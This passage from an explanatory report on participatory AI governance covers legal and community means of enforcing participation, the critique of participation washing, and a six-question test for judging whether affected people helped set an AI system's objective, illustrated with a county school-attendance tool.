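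Employees sometimes have rights that don't depend on a buyer. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

The right does not cover every use of AI at work. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see the data this produced. The right also does not protect people outside the workforce. A works council could challenge software that times caseworkers, but the applicants whom those caseworkers assess have no vote in the council.

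A union can go further by bargaining over how AI is used. The agreement that ended the Writers Guild of America's 148-day strike in 2023 barred Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI and from reducing a writer's credit by treating AI-generated text as source material. If a studio breaks these terms, the union can take it to arbitration. But the agreement governs how studios use AI and doesn't set an objective for the companies that build the models. Winning it also depended on the writers' ability to strike, which welfare applicants don't have.

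### Community ownership

A community that owns the data or the system can decide how it is used, rather than relying on someone else to keep a promise. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, used recordings from its community to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It shares data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which is meant to ensure that Māori benefit. Te Hiku can therefore refuse a company that wants the recordings for another purpose.

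A licence binds only those who obtain the data under it. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on audio from the internet that included spoken Māori, so Te Hiku Media's control over its own recordings did not give it control over every system that processes the language.

Collins Ragnet uses the term *commons governance* for arrangements in which a community keeps authority over a shared resource. The idea draws on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can successfully manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In a data trust, by contrast, the community delegates authority to trustees. A commons keeps decisions closer to the people affected, but it needs more of their time, and some members will have more influence than others because of their age, gender or ethnicity. It also needs permanent funding, because a system can work well for two years and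 then collapse when the grant for its meetings runs out.

| Means | Who can enforce it | Main cost | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Nobody directly; critics can publicise a broken promise | A few hours of staff time | OpenAI's account of its Model Spec survey |
| Participation ledger | Stewards, if the organisation has agreed to obey them | Software, stewards' time and privacy protection | None in long-term use |
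| Contract terms | The buyer, and sometimes a named third party | Legal drafting and audits | Amsterdam's standard clauses |
| Works council rights | The works council, through conciliation and the courts | Negotiating time and expert advice | Germany's Works Constitution Act |
| Collective agreement | The union, through arbitration | Bargaining and possibly a strike | The Writers Guild agreement of 2023 |
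| Community ownership or licence | The community, by refusing access or going to court | Running the system and its governance | Te Hiku Media |

A city that buys a system like the household tool could combine a decision record with a contract that gives a tenants' organisation a veto over new uses. This costs far less than ownership and protects the limits that matter most to tenants. A ledger is worth adding if the supplier updates the model often.

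### The argument for legal force and new owners

Most participants have none of these protections, because nothing required the developer to invite them. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, argue that this is wrong even when the developer treats them well. They draw on the political philosophy concept of *domination*, which means being subject to power that someone else can use as they please. A benevolent dictator's subjects may live comfortably but have no guarantee that this will last. A developer who chooses whom to invite, which suggestions to accept and when to stop listening has a milder form of the same power.

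A good result is therefore not enough. Participants also need rules that developers cannot set aside, which Maas and Moreno Inglés call "participation teeth". The law could not list the right stakeholders for every system, since even hospitals in one country work differently. It could instead require each design process to include an independent person or body trained in involving stakeholders. This party would advise on whom to invite and check what the developers did with the advice they received. The developers would have to disclose that advice and their response to it, and participants could contest that response.

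The proposal does not specify who appoints and pays the independent party. If the developer does both, it can choose someone likely to side with it. A regulator could prevent this by appointing the party itself and charging the developer a fee.

Maas and Moreno Inglés also want to change who owns AI production. A few companies control most of the computing power and investment, and a legal duty to consult wouldn't change that. A company could involve tenants in every product it makes and still never make the one that tenants most want. The alternatives they discuss include co-operatives of workers or users, and James Muldoon's proposal to manage digital assets at the smallest workable level, from local to global. They acknowledge that nobody has a clear plan for making this change. Affected non-users would still need to be involved, because new owners would have their own interests. A drivers'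 co-operative could ignore passengers, much as the graphic workers in UTOPIA overlooked the typists.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that participation is worthwhile. As Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise his 2022 article, participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions. These drawbacks are justified where power is coercive, where effects are pervasive or where people are bound together in a system of cooperation. He argues that AI does not create these conditions, and is coercive only in sectors that are already coercive, such as public administration.

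Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it and nobody can opt out of all of them. But this argument would also apply to electricity and accounting software, and few people would want a workshop on every power station or spreadsheet. The case for legal force doesn't depend on it. Himmelreich himself accepts that welfare, policing and child protection involve coercion, and a developer's goodwill is a poor safeguard in those areas.

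### Participation washing and pseudo-participation

Organizations can meet a legal duty to consult people without acting on what they say. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of cities that require participation workshops before they approve a building project. These workshops can become performances in which the experts ignore what people ask for.

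Sloane and colleagues warn against *participation washing*, in which an organisation claims to have included people but gives them no real power. They compare it with development agencies that manufacture the consent of local communities. They add that people already participate in machine learning without knowing it. Someone who solves a picture puzzle to enter a website may be labelling training data, and someone who follows a route on Google Maps helps it predict traffic. They regard this as work, and want companies to ask people for consent, offer them alternatives and pay them. A company that counted such people as participants could claim to have involved millions, so an assessor should always ask what the participants did.

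*Pseudo-participation* is a closely related term. *The Design of Pseudo-Participation* (Palacin, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) applies it to digital public services and distinguishes two forms. In pseudo-participation *by design*, a digital tool gives people the illusion of taking part, as when a city's website has a comment box that no official reads. In pseudo-participation *in design*, the design process gives the people affected no agency. Sharvari Bondre describes a common case in which a team asks for views only after deciding on the problem and the technical approach.

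Pseudo-participation can do more than waste people's time. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, warns that it can make existing authority look legitimate. Those in charge can then cite the consultation as a reason to go ahead.

Some people reply that limited participation is still better than none. San José's change of plan after consulting residents supports this. Even Sloane and colleagues, who criticise participation washing, accept short-term consultation if the organisers design it for its setting. *The Right to AI* (2025) notes that healthcare and criminal justice may need technical oversight or legal accountability that restricts what participants can decide. The Tech Policy Press article *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for More Inclusive AI Means Getting Stakeholder Engagement Right* argues that engagement is not good in itself and cannot make a harmful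 product acceptable, but that its limits don't excuse failing to improve it.

The reply holds only if organisers are honest, including afterwards, about which decisions were open to participants. A hospital can fairly say "forty patients tested our letters", but turning that into "patients co-designed our AI" is participation washing.

### Six questions for an assessor

An assessor can find out which claim is true by asking six questions in order:

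| Question | What to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What was open? | The invitation, budget and contract, with dates | The organisation had already fixed the purpose and target |
| 2. Who decided? | A name beside each decision | The record mentions only "the team" |
| 3. What changed? | The purpose, target, measures and threshold before and after | Only the wording and screens changed |
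| 4. What did the organisation refuse, and why? | Every rejected recommendation, with a reason | Objections appear as "out of scope" or not at all |
| 5. Could anyone have stopped the project? | Minutes of the meeting that considered stopping, and the cancellation terms | Nobody discussed it, or stopping was unaffordable |
| 6. Who approves later changes of purpose? | A written rule and a log of updates | A manager or supplier can add a use alone |

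The order of the questions matters because a long list of changes means little if participants could change only minor details, such as the colour of the buttons. If neither the purpose nor the target was ever open to change, the assessor can already conclude that participants did not help to set the objective. The answers to the remaining questions show whether they influenced anything else and whether they will have a say in future.

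A group may compare several targets and endorse the original one, so an unchanged objective is not always a failure. In that case, the record should show the alternatives and the group's reasons. An organisation should not have to accept every recommendation, since participants may want opposite things.

The assessor should ask for the full counts behind any summary figure. In a workshop that Mushkani describes, residents made 2,100 judgements comparing an image model tuned to local preferences with the original. They favoured the tuned model 700 times, the original 300 times and neither 1,100 times. A report that residents preferred the tuned model by more than two to one would be accurate, but it would omit that they preferred neither in more than half of the judgements. The assessor should also speak to some participants without the organisation present, including at least one who disagreed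 with the result or left early.

For the fifth question, the assessor should record who had the power to stop the project and whether the people affected could make that person consider stopping it. It is not enough that someone at the top could have cancelled the project. In Amsterdam, the alderman could stop Smart Check, but the Participation Council could only give advice.

A new prediction target, a new group of people to score or a new recipient of the scores can change what a system is for, so the sixth question covers these as well as a rewritten mission statement. CSIRO's *Monitor and evaluate during deployment*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, recommends involving stakeholders in a final review and sign-off, particularly if their advice led to major changes. It also recommends that newly affected groups take part in monitoring and retraining. If the city extended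 its household tool to pensioners, for instance, pensioners should join the group that approves the change.

### How the test compares with an assurance prototype

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a much broader assessment. Outside experts interview people involved with a system, examine its documents and data, and grade each stage of its development as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. They grade both the process and its outcome, then write a report with recommendations.

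Several of the criteria concern the objective:

| Criterion | What earns the top grade for process | What the six questions add |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | The team explored enough non-AI options in great depth | Whether the people affected could choose one |
| Problem formulation | The team compared enough ways to turn the aim into a technical task, and did preliminary work before choosing | Who made the choice |
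| Stakeholder engagement | Representatives of all relevant groups took part in their assigned roles and can easily give feedback | What the roles allowed them to decide |
| Documentation | The team documented every process at this stage in an accessible form | Whether the record includes refusals and reasons |

The prototype is better than the six questions for judging whether a team thought carefully, because the questions would not reveal that a team had tried only one way to formulate the problem, or that the project was technically unrealistic. But a process can get a high grade from the prototype even if affected people decided nothing. The prototype relies on a matrix that assigns each group a level of responsibility, and Kim and colleagues leave the levels blank because they differ between systems. An organisation could enter "informed" for affected communities, inform them, and meet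 that part of the standard.

The top grade for the outcome of stakeholder engagement also needs rewording. It applies when all stakeholder input "has not been incorporated", where the "not" is presumably a mistake. Even with that corrected, a team could hardly incorporate all input when stakeholders disagree. It would be fairer to ask what input the organisation refused and why.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people, including leaders, developers and three users of the housing tool, but nobody from the affected communities. One of those users doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. They did not examine either system's data or performance, so they tested only part of the method.

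The interviews still revealed a serious failure in setting an objective. The company built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. The team did not adequately consult the intended users at the start, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing and never went into use. Kim and colleagues conclude that if resources are short, an outside assessment may be most valuable at the beginning. Staff changed during both projects, which is another reason to collect evidence early.

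Getting access may be the hardest part of an outside assessment. One of the six experts the researchers consulted could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to one. The prototype includes a separate overall verdict of "inadequate access" for organisations that cooperate only partly. An assessor who uses the six questions should include the same verdict, so that an organisation can't pass by withholding its records.

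### A record that looks good and fails

Suppose a county publishes this record of its work on a tool that predicts which pupils will often miss school:

> From March to June, we held six workshops with 84 parents, pupils and teachers. We paid everyone and provided interpreters in four languages. Participants made 212 suggestions, and we adopted 171. They rated the workshops 4.6 out of 5. A parents' panel will review the tool twice a year.

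The assessor asks for the documents behind it and works through the questions:

1. **What was open?** The county signed the contract in January. It already set the purpose, and the target of predicting who would miss more than 10% of school days. The invitation asked parents to "help shape" the tool and did not mention the contract.
2. **Who decided?** The record attributes every decision to "the project team".
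3. **What changed?** The purpose, target and threshold were the same in June as in January. All 171 adopted suggestions concerned the tool's name, its screens or the letters to parents.
4. **What did the county refuse, and why?** It marked the other 41 suggestions "out of scope". Seventeen of them asked for a later school bus, and nine asked the county to deal with bullying first.
5. **Could anyone have stopped the project?** No workshop discussed stopping, and cancelling would have cost the county most of the contract's price.
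6. **Who approves later changes of purpose?** The parents' panel can comment, but the head of attendance can add uses alone. The scores could go to the officers who fine parents without anyone asking the panel.

The record fails on every question, even though the participants were well paid, had interpreters and were happy. Under the assurance prototype, the county might still get a high grade for stakeholder engagement, though it would lose marks for not exploring alternatives such as the bus.

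The workshops had some value, since parents may now understand the letters. The county could correct its account by describing the workshops as a test of the letters and screens. To claim that parents helped set the objective, it would have to reopen the choice of target before renewing the contract, include the bus and the bullying among the alternatives, and give the panel a veto over new uses.
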